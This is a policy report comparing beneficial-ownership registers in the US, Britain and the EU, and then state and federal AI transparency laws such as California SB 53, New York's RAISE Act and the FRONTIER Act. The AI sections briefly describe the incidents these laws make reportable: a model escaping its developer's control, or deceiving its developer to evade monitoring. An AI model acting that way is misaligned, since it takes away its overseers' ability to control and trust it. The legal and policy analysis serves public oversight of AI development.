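The EU adopted replacement rules in 2024, which Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) describes article by article. Journalists, campaign groups and academics who work on money laundering no longer have to prove their interest company by company. They can see an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake, as well as past owners. The register must not alert a company when someone looks it up, or reveal to an owner which journalist or campaigner did. Officials have 12 working days to decide on an application and can extend this to 24. Approval lasts three years, and other member states must accept it as proof of the applicant's occupation.

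Most EU countries missed the July 10, 2026 deadline for the rules on access, and on September 25 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 18 of the 27 members. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, checked what they had done by late November. Austria had a working system, Greece had passed a law but not started it, and Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament. He found no new steps in eleven countries, though some, such as France and Luxembourg, already ran some form of legitimate-interest access.

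To comply with the EU rules, a few countries must close registers that are still open. Bulgaria will end free access by December 17, 2027, according to Соколова and Николов (2026) in *България затваря достъпа до действителните собственици на фирмите заради ЕС*, published on the news site Mediapool. Anyone could still look up a company's owner in Estonia's register in November 2026, according to Teige (2026) in *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership*.

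Meanwhile, EU reporting rules are getting stricter. From July 2027, companies will have to report a change of owner within 28 days and check their ownership information every year. A bank that finds an error will have to ask its customer to correct the register. Foreign companies will have to report their owners if they buy property in the EU, so Harbor Lane could not hide Reed's ownership of a house in Paris either.

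### Losing readers and losing the duty

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Who pushed** | Campaigners, then banks and police | The prime minister and campaigners | EU lawmakers and campaigners |
| **What triggered action** | No single event | The 2013 G8 summit, then the invasion of Ukraine | No clear trigger in 2015; perhaps the Panama Papers in 2018 |
| **Who may see the data** | Government agencies; banks and local police were still waiting in 2026 | Anyone | Authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest |
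| **Who checks it** | Nobody has to | Companies House checks identities | National registers, with help from banks |
| **Main setback** | The Treasury's 2025 exemption | False entries | The 2022 ruling |
| **What survived** | Reports from about 20,000 foreign companies | All of it, with additions | The duty to report, but not the right of public access |

Many people can no longer read the European registers, though the registers still hold their information. The American register was never open to the public, and nearly all the companies that once had to report to it no longer have to.

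Public access may help a register survive by giving it more defenders, but a reporting duty can continue without it. In Britain, businesses, banks and credit agencies use the register every day, and complaints about bad data led to more checking instead of repeal. In the EU, several countries closed their registers to the public, but the reporting duty remained.

A better explanation for the EU is that no single official could cancel the duty. A finance minister who exempted a country's own companies would be breaking EU law, and the Commission could take that country to court. Changing the directive itself requires the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of governments. In Washington, the Treasury secretary could exempt companies with two colleagues' signatures. A court did overrule the EU's lawmakers on who could read the data, but its ruling did not affect the collection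 of names. Two owners won that case without the help of a large trade association, which suggests that the size of the opposition matters less in court than in Congress.

The American coalition looks less essential in light of Britain's experience. Britain's government led the campaign itself and had a national filing office that could run the register, so it had no equivalent of the American secretaries of state to win over. Supporters in the United States needed the banks partly because they lacked a government with a dependable majority. The way supporters framed the issue doesn't clearly distinguish the two countries either. Cameron began with tax evasion, and McGlynn now urges Britain to present ownership data as a national security issue, which American supporters did for years without saving their law.

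Britain also had more room to answer privacy complaints, because it had left the EU by 2022 and the ruling didn't bind it. Since 2025, people have in most cases been able to apply to hide their home address, signature and exact date of birth, while their names stay public.

Legally, though, the British register may be the easiest of the three to abolish, because a government with a majority could repeal it as readily as Cameron's created it. But McGlynn points out that governments led by both main parties have supported ownership transparency since 2013. Conservative-led governments set up the register and extended it after the invasion, and a Labour government made the identity checks compulsory.

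## Measured costs and benefits of disclosure

*The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) reports that nearly 100 countries had set up ownership registers by early 2025, but researchers had rarely tested whether the registers work. The American register stopped covering most of its companies before anyone could measure its effect on crime. The available evidence consists of official cost forecasts, a few studies of closely related rules, and audits showing how little the register was used.

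### What it cost to file

In its 2022 rule, FinCEN estimated that a company as simple as a small LLC owned and run by one person would spend about 90 minutes learning what to do, gathering the owner's details and filing, and it valued that time at about $85. According to GAO, FinCEN expected 32,556,929 companies to file. If all of them had been this simple, the total cost would have been about $2.8 billion.

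FinCEN's own estimate was about ten times as high, nearly $30 billion over the first two years. It assumed that roughly two-fifths of companies had more complicated ownership, and that the most complicated would spend about $2,600 each, mostly on professional fees. The 19 million or so simple companies accounted for only about $1.6 billion. FinCEN attributed most of the cost to companies with several owners or with other companies above them, though opponents used the total to argue that the law was crushing small business.

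All of these figures are forecasts, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. Sibley, a defender of the law, allowed ten minutes for filling in the form. At FinCEN's hourly rate, that would cost less than $10 per company and about $300 million for all companies, roughly a hundredth of FinCEN's estimated total.

FinCEN also made the duty more expensive than Congress required. Kemppainen notes that its rule gave companies thirty days to report a change, instead of the year the act allowed.

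FinCEN wrote in 2022 that the reports would make it harder for criminals to hide behind shell companies, but it did not estimate the dollar value of this benefit. Kemppainen concludes that the costs substantially exceeded the expected benefits, which is hard to establish when only the costs have a dollar estimate. She counts all of the estimated $300 billion in yearly criminal proceeds as "lost" to money laundering, though most of that money would still change hands if every company named its owner.

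The $300 billion can still give a rough idea of scale. The register would have had to prevent about 5 percent of criminal proceeds in each of its first two years to cover its cost by this measure. FinCEN expected the yearly cost to fall to under $6 billion once the initial reports were in, which would have reduced the required share to about 2 percent. Nobody knows whether a register could prevent that much. Criminal proceeds are also a poor measure of harm, because the harm a fentanyl dealer does is much greater than the dealer's income.

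Britain has slightly better figures. A government review published in 2019 found that the typical company put the cost of complying with the ownership rules at around £125. Other government research that year estimated that the data held by Companies House was worth £1 billion to £3 billion a year to its users. Open Ownership says British experience shows that the economic benefits of ownership transparency outweigh the cost of compliance.

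That conclusion is plausible for Britain, but the larger figure covers everything Companies House publishes, including company accounts and directors' names. It also measures the data's value to lenders, suppliers and others who look companies up for free. Hardly any of that value could have existed in the United States, where the public couldn't search the register.

### Asking for an anonymous company

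The best evidence on how easily people can get anonymous companies comes from an experiment in *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company, stressed confidentiality and asked what identity documents were needed. International standards required the firms to identify their customers.

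Of the firms that replied, 48 percent didn't ask for proper identification, which the researchers defined as a certified copy of a government photo document. Twenty-two percent of replies asked for no identification at all. One firm had replied to an earlier inquiry, "Regarding confidentiality, no information is taken, so none can be given."

American firms were about as lax as others or much laxer, depending on whether one counts the firms that never answered. When every email is counted, a customer would have had to approach about 11 American firms to be offered a company without showing any document, compared with 12 firms elsewhere. Among the firms that replied, 41.5 percent of the American ones asked for no documents, compared with 16.5 percent of the others. The researchers later asked the silent firms whether they were still in business, and the great majority ignored that harmless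 question too, so caution probably doesn't explain their silence. For Reed, the invented official with the hidden house, the count of 11 matters more, since it means he could have found a willing firm with an afternoon of emails.

The researchers assigned the wording of the emails at random, so that any difference in replies came from the wording. Consultants who came from countries known for corruption and worked in government procurement received fewer replies, but the firms that did reply were less likely to ask them for certified documents. Quoting the international rules made no difference. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality reduced the share of firms that asked for certified documents from 18.9 to 14.2 percent.

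Firms in tax havens followed the rules much more often than firms in rich countries. A customer would have needed to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens to get an untraceable company, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, found the same gap between rich countries and others, but it comes from the same research program, so it isn't an independent check.

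The experiment's designers recommended licensing the firms that set up companies and making them check passports, although the experiment is often taken as an argument for registers. Several countries that did this had near-perfect records in the experiment, while few if any registries, the designers wrote, had the capacity or the desire to identify owners. The CTA instead put the duty to identify owners on the companies themselves.

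In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) reported on a second round of about 5,400 approaches, made in 2020 and 2021 after a decade in which many governments had tightened their rules.

| Result of each approach | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
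| Weaker identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Behavior was only slightly worse in the second round, and the two rounds used different lists of firms, so the researchers claim only that they found no improvement. They also compared the first round's results with a database of countries' laws. Stricter laws went with better behavior, but differences in the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the differences in behavior.

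The second round provides little evidence about registers, because the researchers recorded only whether the firm setting up the company asked for documents. A British firm could ask for none while its customer still had a legal duty to name the owner on the public register. Findley and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but doubt that the registers deserved much credit, since nobody was checking entries such as one in the British register that listed the owner as a Mr. Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven."

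### Did buyers of expensive homes go away?

A second group of studies looked at what people did after they had to disclose. FinCEN's orders on homes that companies bought without a mortgage, which had helped change the realtors' minds about disclosure, took effect in March 2016. At first they required title insurers to report who owned companies that paid more than $3 million for a home in Manhattan or $1 million in Miami. FinCEN later extended the orders to 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000.

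In *Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets*, Hundtofte and Rantala (2018) used records from the property website Zillow to study the effect of the orders. They reported that cash purchases by companies fell by about 70 percent. In a summary for ProMarket (2018), they put the fall in weekly dollar volume at 66 percent, equivalent to $45 billion a year in the 17 states and the District of Columbia that they covered. They reasoned that the orders should not have affected buyers who used companies for reasons other than secrecy, so the size of the fall showed how much money came from buyers seeking anonymity.

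Hundtofte and Rantala also found that purchases fell just as clearly in places the orders didn't cover. They suspected that buyers everywhere feared the rules would spread. That is possible, but a problem in the data would also show up everywhere at once.

Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, concluded that the data was the likely cause. Using the same source, they identified company buyers by searching buyers' names for words that mark a company, because the buyer-type field was not always available. They then compared counties under the orders with similar counties that were not, before and after each order, in a sample of 22 million purchases from 2015 to 2019. The orders had no lasting effect on the number, value or share of cash purchases by companies.

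They also looked for signs that buyers were dodging the orders and found none. Purchases didn't bunch just under the price thresholds, and buyers didn't switch to trusts, which the orders exempted. Even companies registered in Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming bought as many homes as before.

The 2022 study is more convincing because it has a comparison group and can explain the earlier result. Collin and colleagues think the orders failed to deter anyone because FinCEN barely enforced them. The authorities had not publicly linked any seizure or criminal investigation to the reports. The researchers consider it less likely that dirty money did leave but made up too small a share of the market for its departure to show.

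Neither study measures whether the reports helped the police. The reporting requirement could fail to deter a launderer from buying houses but still help investigators catch him. FinCEN told Congress's auditors that, as of mid-2019, 37 percent of the reported purchases involved someone who was also the subject of a suspicious activity report. Banks routinely file such reports on large cash transfers by companies, so the overlap may show only that both systems flag the same sort of transaction.

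### A public register with a penalty

Disclosure seems to have worked better in Britain. Brookings reported that new Scottish limited partnerships, a type of firm that money launderers favored, fell by more than 70 percent once they had to name their owners. The drop doesn't show that crime fell, because launderers may have registered firms in other countries instead.

Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi studied the British register of foreign companies that own land, which Parliament created after Russia invaded Ukraine. They filed their method before assembling the outcome data, which made it harder to choose a method for the result it gave. They compared purchases by companies from tax havens with those by companies from other foreign countries. Purchases by the tax-haven companies fell and stayed lower, and their total holdings ended up about 5 percent below those of the comparison group.

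Sanctions on Russians began at the same time and could have caused the fall, but the fall persisted when Collin and colleagues left out the havens that Russians prefer. They found no sign that buyers had moved to suspicious British companies instead, and no effect on house prices.

Holdings fell modestly, and existing owners mostly didn't sell. Many had no need to, because a significant share of the companies had kept their real owners off the register, for example by using trusts. Holdings fell less in the havens that had more such companies.

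The authors credit the difference between the British and American results to Britain's public register, since the American orders sent the names only to law enforcement. That may be right, but Britain also refused to register a foreign company as the owner of a property until it had filed, so a buyer who ignored the rule didn't get legal title. Buyers who ignored the American orders risked little. The two studies can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the British penalty.

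### Who used the American register

The CTA's register held about 16.4 million reports in March 2026, all but about 15,000 from American companies, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026). Six agencies searched the register in the pilot: the FBI, the Secret Service, the Postal Inspection Service, the Drug Enforcement Administration, Homeland Security Investigations and IRS Criminal Investigation. Their searches increased from June to September 2024, dropped sharply in October and generally stayed low until March 2026.

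FinCEN blamed the drop on the lawsuits and the changes to the program. That explanation fits 2025, but the two court orders it cited came in December 2024 and January 2025, after the drop. The small number of companies in the register may be a better explanation. Only about a fifth of those required to report had done so by early November, so an investigator who looked up ten companies would have found perhaps two and might reasonably have stopped looking.

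Three of the six agencies no longer have access. The postal inspectors and the tax investigators gave it up in the summer of 2025, and the FBI's agreement expired in February 2026. In August 2025, FinCEN was processing requests from 22 more agencies, but by March 2026 it had completed an agreement with only one, an office within the Treasury.

Eleven of the 22 were inspectors general, who look for fraud in government programs. They had told GAO that existing federal, state and commercial data made it hard to identify companies' owners. Companies applying for federal contracts and grants, for example, don't have to name their beneficial owners. GAO's *Limited Corporate Transparency Opens the Door for Fraud & Other Crimes*, published in October 2026, describes people who stole identities to register shell companies and bill Medicare, the health program for older Americans. Others listed a "straw"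 owner on the paperwork, as Reed would do with a nominee.

The auditors wrote that hundreds of billions of federal dollars were vulnerable to this kind of fraud. That figure covers money that passes through programs where owners can hide their identities, and nobody has worked out how much of it is lost to fraud. Rebecca Shea, a director at GAO, said in an interview, "we don't really know how frequently this happens."

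Individual cases don't settle whether disclosure helps investigators either. GAO describes Luis Reinaldo Ramirez, who laundered about $16.5 million in drug money through Wyoming shell companies and was sentenced to ten years in May 2024. The case shows that criminals use American shell companies, but Ramirez pleaded guilty in December 2023, before any company had reported to the register, so investigators managed without it. A register might have made the case quicker, but finding out would require comparing it with similar cases in which investigators had the owners' names.

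### Why the costs had numbers and the benefits did not

FinCEN could estimate the law's cost before anyone had filed, using only the number of companies, the hours each would spend and the value of an hour. Estimating the benefits would have required guessing how many crimes the register would prevent or solve, and investigations can take years. An owner who spent 90 minutes on the form in 2024 knew the cost that day, but people will never know if they avoided being defrauded because a shell company was too risky to set up.

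Without data on the benefits of disclosure, supporters often used figures for the size of the problem. Open Ownership cites a forecast that counterfeit and pirated goods would be worth about $3 trillion worldwide by 2022, and a survey in which 91 percent of executives thought it important to know who owned the companies they dealt with. These are reasons to try a register, but they don't measure how much it would help. The campaign's evaluators listed the lack of data on benefits among the barriers to reform.

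Companies formed in 2024 had to report within months, while older ones had until January 2025, so researchers could have compared how quickly investigators traced the two groups. The six pilot agencies could also have recorded whether each search turned up a name they didn't already have. These measurements would have shown whether the register spared investigators rounds of subpoenas, which was the justification for creating it, though they would not have produced a dollar figure to compare with the $30 billion.

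The Treasury made its decision without such evidence. In its 2024 risk assessment, the department called the lack of timely access to owners' names the most significant gap in its defenses against money laundering. A year later it came to the opposite conclusion for American companies, and GAO found no supporting analysis in the material published with the rule.

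## AI transparency laws and the industry's opposition

AI transparency laws are too new for anyone to have measured their costs or benefits. California's law, the first, took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow on January 1, 2027. All three require frontier developers, which train the most capable models, to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state. Congress has considered both a national version and proposals to cancel the state laws. AI executives and investors have spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, some to stop such laws and others to defend them.

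### California's two attempts

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that went far beyond disclosure. *SB 53* (2025), a briefing on Wiener's next bill by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, says SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a powerful model, install a way to shut it down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by CSIS, a Washington research institute, adds that SB 1047 placed duties on companies that supply computing power.

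The industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed the matter was urgent but said any rules had to rest on evidence and be able to change with the technology. He then convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out those recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025. In July legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators, but removed it before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

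The law's text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. Each of these developers has to publish a short report with every new model, giving such facts as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The heavier duties fall only on developers that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million the year before. They must:

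1. Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the danger, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
2. Publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and disclose how far outsiders took part.
3. Send the state a confidential summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally.

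All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The AI model must have contributed materially to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

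Suppose a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model for dangerous knowledge. If the company skips the test for one model, it has broken the law and can owe up to $1 million. But because the company decides what its framework promises, it can also remove the promise, publish the new version with its reasons for the change within 30 days, and then legally skip the test.

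### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill was much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have required large developers to have a yearly outside audit and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but only after legislators had agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity."

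Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, shows that the amendments replaced most of the act with California's wording. They removed the audits, the release ban and the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. A few changes made the law stricter. A catastrophe is now defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100, and the state's Department of Financial Services, an experienced regulator, can write further rules.

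Illinois legislators, by contrast, kept audits in their AI bill, SB 315, although TechNet, a lobby group of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standards to follow. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted no. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

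| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Status** | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force from January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
| **Public safety framework** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
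| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| **Outside audit** | No | No | Every year |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Owners named to the state** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Fate of the toughest parts** | SB 1047's shutdown and release rules left out; outside evaluators added, then removed | Audits, release ban, whistleblower section and higher fines removed | Audits kept |

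New York and Illinois also require large developers to tell the state who owns them. On New York's form, developers must list "certain beneficial owners", and which ones depends on whether the company's shares trade publicly. The state can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or leaving false information uncorrected, twice the $500 a day under the Corporate Transparency Act. On the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she vetoed ownership reporting for ordinary New York LLCs. Large AI developers still have to report their owners, but there are only a handful of them, and none is a small business.

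Other states have similar bills pending. CSIS reports that Michigan's would require outside evaluations, while Massachusetts' would only make developers disclose whether they used any.

The European Union requires more of AI developers than any American state does. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the EU presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights, which the American laws leave out. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion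 in revenue could be fined €300 million, while New York could fine it $3 million for a repeat violation. However, the AI Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators.

### Attempts to override the states

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would undo all three state laws at once. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the proposals by the research group Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI models and systems. Negotiators cut it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, an earlier version of which had included the Corporate Transparency Act, but they dropped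 the idea in early December.

President Trump then issued an executive order. It created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers thought the California and New York laws could be "prime targets". But a president can't cancel a state law by order, and Cooley advised developers to keep complying until Congress or a court acted. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, including those on how companies develop models.

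The administration became more interested in safety the next month, when the AI developer Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered requiring the government to review such models before release, but the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary program.

That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal disclosure duties with preemption. Developers would have had to publish frameworks and report incidents, much as in California. Large developers would also have had to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" every six months to check that they complied and that their precautions were adequate. No state requires such a check. Fines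 could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

In exchange, the draft would have suspended, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how companies offer and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that the laws in California, New York and Illinois would have been affected most, and points out that the boundary between development and use is hard to draw. For example, a state might require a chatbot to refuse certain requests, and the developer might have to retrain the model to comply. The draft also left out the duty to name owners.

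Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little against the "dangers of advanced AI".

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors said uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size, using totals for the previous three years.

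| | Large developer | Very large developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Revenue over** | $50 million | $5 billion |
| **Spending on AI development of at least** | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| **Public framework and yearly audit** | Yes | Yes |
| **Licensed verifier judges whether precautions are adequate** | No | Yes |

The verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is much harder than judging whether a company followed its own framework. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored. Verifiers would also have to show that they were independent of the AI industry.

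Anyone who followed the ownership law would notice the bill's clause on coverage. A Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but could not lower them. The official is supposed to choose the level that best covers the dangerous models and leaves out the rest, but could use this power only to take companies out of the law.

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, tried to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He was responding to an incident involving OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

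Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both houses, and President Trump, who wants preemption, could veto the bill that Congress passes.

### The industry's arguments

Developers' most common argument is that state laws would create a patchwork. A company normally releases one model for the whole country, so it can't easily follow fifty different rules about how to build it. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects in the past few years, and the argument is a good one against fifty conflicting sets of laws.

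The industry's objection that laws differ from state to state is weaker against the three frontier laws, because legislators copied their definitions and most of their duties from one another. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency, meets all three deadlines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three have in effect set a national standard. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. The laws also let a state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of some duties, though Illinois will do so only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as its own.

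OpenAI seems to have accepted this. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who works on policy at the company, told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was best placed to lead on safety, but she also saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in "advancing aligned frameworks." The states' requirements could still diverge, especially if New York's regulator uses its power to add reporting duties.

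Trade groups also argue that disclosure exposes business secrets. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, told California legislators in 2025 that a developer could reveal its strategy even by describing what it had redacted. It added that competitors could study the reports and criminals could exploit any weaknesses disclosed in them.

California's law addresses most of these objections. Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain a redaction only as far as those concerns allow. The public can't obtain the incident reports or the summaries about internal models through a records request, and will see only an anonymized yearly report. The larger risk is probably that companies will redact too much, though they must keep the full versions for five years, so an investigator could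 check them.

In its letter, the Chamber also objected to burdens on startups and a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. By September 2025, when the official briefing reprinted the letter, the bill no longer had that threshold, and only developers with more than $500 million in revenue had to publish a framework. The complaint that "catastrophic risk" is vague has more merit. There is no agreed way to tell in advance that a model might escape its developer's control, just as small businesses struggled to say who had "substantial control" of a company. TechNet's objection to the audits is similar, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors took it seriously enough to propose licensing the auditors.

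The third argument is that regulation could help China catch up with the United States in AI. The Trump administration describes its AI policy as a race that the United States must win, and says regulation is slowing the country down. If a law delayed every American model by several months, that would be a serious drawback, because foreign rivals would keep developing theirs. The Chamber of Progress warned that the California bill could push development out of the state or the country.

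SB 1047 was open to this objection because it could have stopped a company from releasing a model. The laws that passed are much less open to it. A developer in California can publish its report on the same day as the model and doesn't need anyone's permission to release it. It has to document what it has done, which takes staff time but causes little or no delay. The proposed federal verifiers might cause more delay, depending on what happens when one reports that a company's precautions are inadequate.

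### Do weak laws serve the firms?

Critics on the other side suspect that developers like these laws because they require so little. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" passed. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The bill's sponsors, led by the Secure AI Project, told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing." In 2025 Anthropic published a model framework for legislators, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill.

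A company could benefit from a law like this because it can tell the public that the government regulates it, and because legislators who have just passed one AI law may feel less need for another. The law also binds competitors that disclose less. This benefits the public too, since the legislature acted because not all developers reported consistently.

The definition of an incident supports the critics. In California and New York, a developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The same condition applies to losing control of a model. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts even without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Regulators will therefore hear little about near misses, from which they could learn the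 most. The FRONTIER Act would drop the condition about injury for both theft and loss of control.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. A penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and much less for the largest. A penalty may still hurt, because each violation counts separately and a finding that a developer lied about safety would be embarrassing.

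Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, helped shape Illinois's audit law and called it a huge step forward. But he told Dougherty that auditors will check only whether a company follows its framework. A company could follow a poor framework perfectly and still release something dangerous.

The industry's trade groups would hardly have fought these laws if the laws only served the industry. The official list of opponents of SB 53 included TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. No frontier developer was on the list, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The most likely explanation is that the laws added little burden for the leading developers, which already did most of what the laws require, while other technology companies feared that stricter rules would follow and apply to them.

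The charge is most serious when a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones. The 2025 moratorium fits that description because it offered nothing in return. The June 2026 draft fits less well because its twice-yearly checks went further than any of the laws it would have suspended.

### Money on both sides

AI executives and investors have built two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

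| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Main backers** | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| **Wants** | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |

Leading the Future began in August 2025. The Brockmans gave it $25 million that year, and Andreessen and Horowitz have given $25 million each. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. OpenAI's position is therefore unclear, since the company supported the Illinois law while its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a campaign to override such laws.

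Public First started a few months later to oppose it. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) analysis for The Intercept, Amodei gave $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit connected with the network, on condition that none of that money went to elections.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts political money from AI companies and their leaders at over $180 million before the 2026 elections. The center, which campaigns for limits on election spending, compares the effort with those of the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries. The cryptocurrency comparison is apt because Leading the Future copied the methods of Fairshake, a crypto super PAC. But the total includes money from Anthropic, which wants more regulation, whereas oil companies never funded a rival campaign on that scale for regulation of their own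 industry.

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks for or against him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him.

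Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, was the side that spent less. It is hard to tell from the result whether the money changed votes. A legislator in another state might still conclude that writing an AI law is likely to attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked AI. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. A super PAC that wants tougher AI rules commissioned the poll, so the results may overstate the effect.

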